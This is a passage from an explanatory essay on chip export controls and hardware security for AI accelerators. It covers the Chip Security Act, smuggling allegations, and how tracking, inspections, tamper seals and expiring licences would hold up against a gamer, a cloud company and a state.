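The Senate put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had given lawmakers feedback on the chip measures but had not endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the act in the final bill. It says the act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

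An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument is harder to maintain now that NVIDIA requires some of its customers to use tracking. But NVIDIA's software depends on operators agreeing to install it, which smugglers won't do.

### A player, a cloud company and a state

A console owner works alone with a small budget, so a target like Microsoft's $600 for the Xbox One makes sense. An owner also has no contract to lose and usually risks nothing worse than a ban from online services.

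A cloud company can easily afford a $1,000 interposer and has direct access to thousands of servers. The risk of being caught deters it, because it could lose contracts, customers, and its supply of new chips. An employee with a key to the server room may worry less about those losses. Either one needs to steal the weights only once, because the thief can then keep copying them.

A state that holds smuggled chips has no contract with the vendor, and the vendor can't cut off its supply because it was never allowed to buy the chips. It can pay for laboratories and electron microscopes and ruin dozens of chips while developing an attack. To steal a model's weights, it too needs to break only one machine.

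Location rules are different because the state has to defeat them on every chip. If it has 10,000 chips with separate keys, and a technician needs one working day to extract each key, the job would take one person about 40 years. The state could assign 40 people and finish in a year, and might think that worthwhile for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. But the vendor could revoke any extracted keys it identified during that year. If the chips had a boot ROM bug as easy to exploit as the Switch's, separate keys would hardly slow the state down.

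### Inspections, seals and expiring licences

Inspectors can check things that a server can't, but people can fool them too. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling group did this with replica servers. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes allegations that the group put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels onto other machines. Exame reports that a company in the alleged scheme bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025. A court has not yet ruled on these claims.

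Inspection works much better with attestation. A dummy server with a real label can't sign a fresh challenge, so an inspector could expose it by asking for a signature on the spot. If smugglers have extracted the real chip's key, the inspector could also give the machine a large calculation that only a real GPU can finish in time. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA plans to combine its software with checks at customers' sites after delivery.

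Tamper evidence matters most for the memory attacks. An interposer is visible to anyone who opens the server, but the attacker can remove it before an inspection and keep the stolen key. A broken seal on the case, or a sensor that records each opening, shows that somebody could have installed an interposer. The verifier can then stop trusting that machine even without proof of an attack. An ordinary sticker isn't enough, because it can be removed with a hair dryer.

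A vendor could also make chips that need a current licence to run at full speed. Each licence would last, say, 90 days, and the vendor would renew it only after a successful location check or inspection. Pirates can avoid Nintendo's checks by keeping a Switch offline, but this wouldn't work for chip smugglers because the chip would slow down once its licence expired.

The chip would have to enforce the time limit itself, so its holder could attack that check with voltage faults, as modchips do on the Switch. The chip would also need a clock or counter that the holder can't reset. The key for signing licences would be as valuable as Sony's root key, because anyone who obtained it could license every smuggled chip. And if the vendor's licence server failed or was hacked, honest customers' machines would slow down or stop. NVIDIA's warning about permanent flaws deserves serious attention here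 because its GPUs are in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

For confidential computing, renewal is simpler because the developer's server can enforce it. The developer can demand a new attestation report every day and refuse to send the next model to a machine that fails. This limits how long a stolen key is useful, although the thief keeps any weights already copied.
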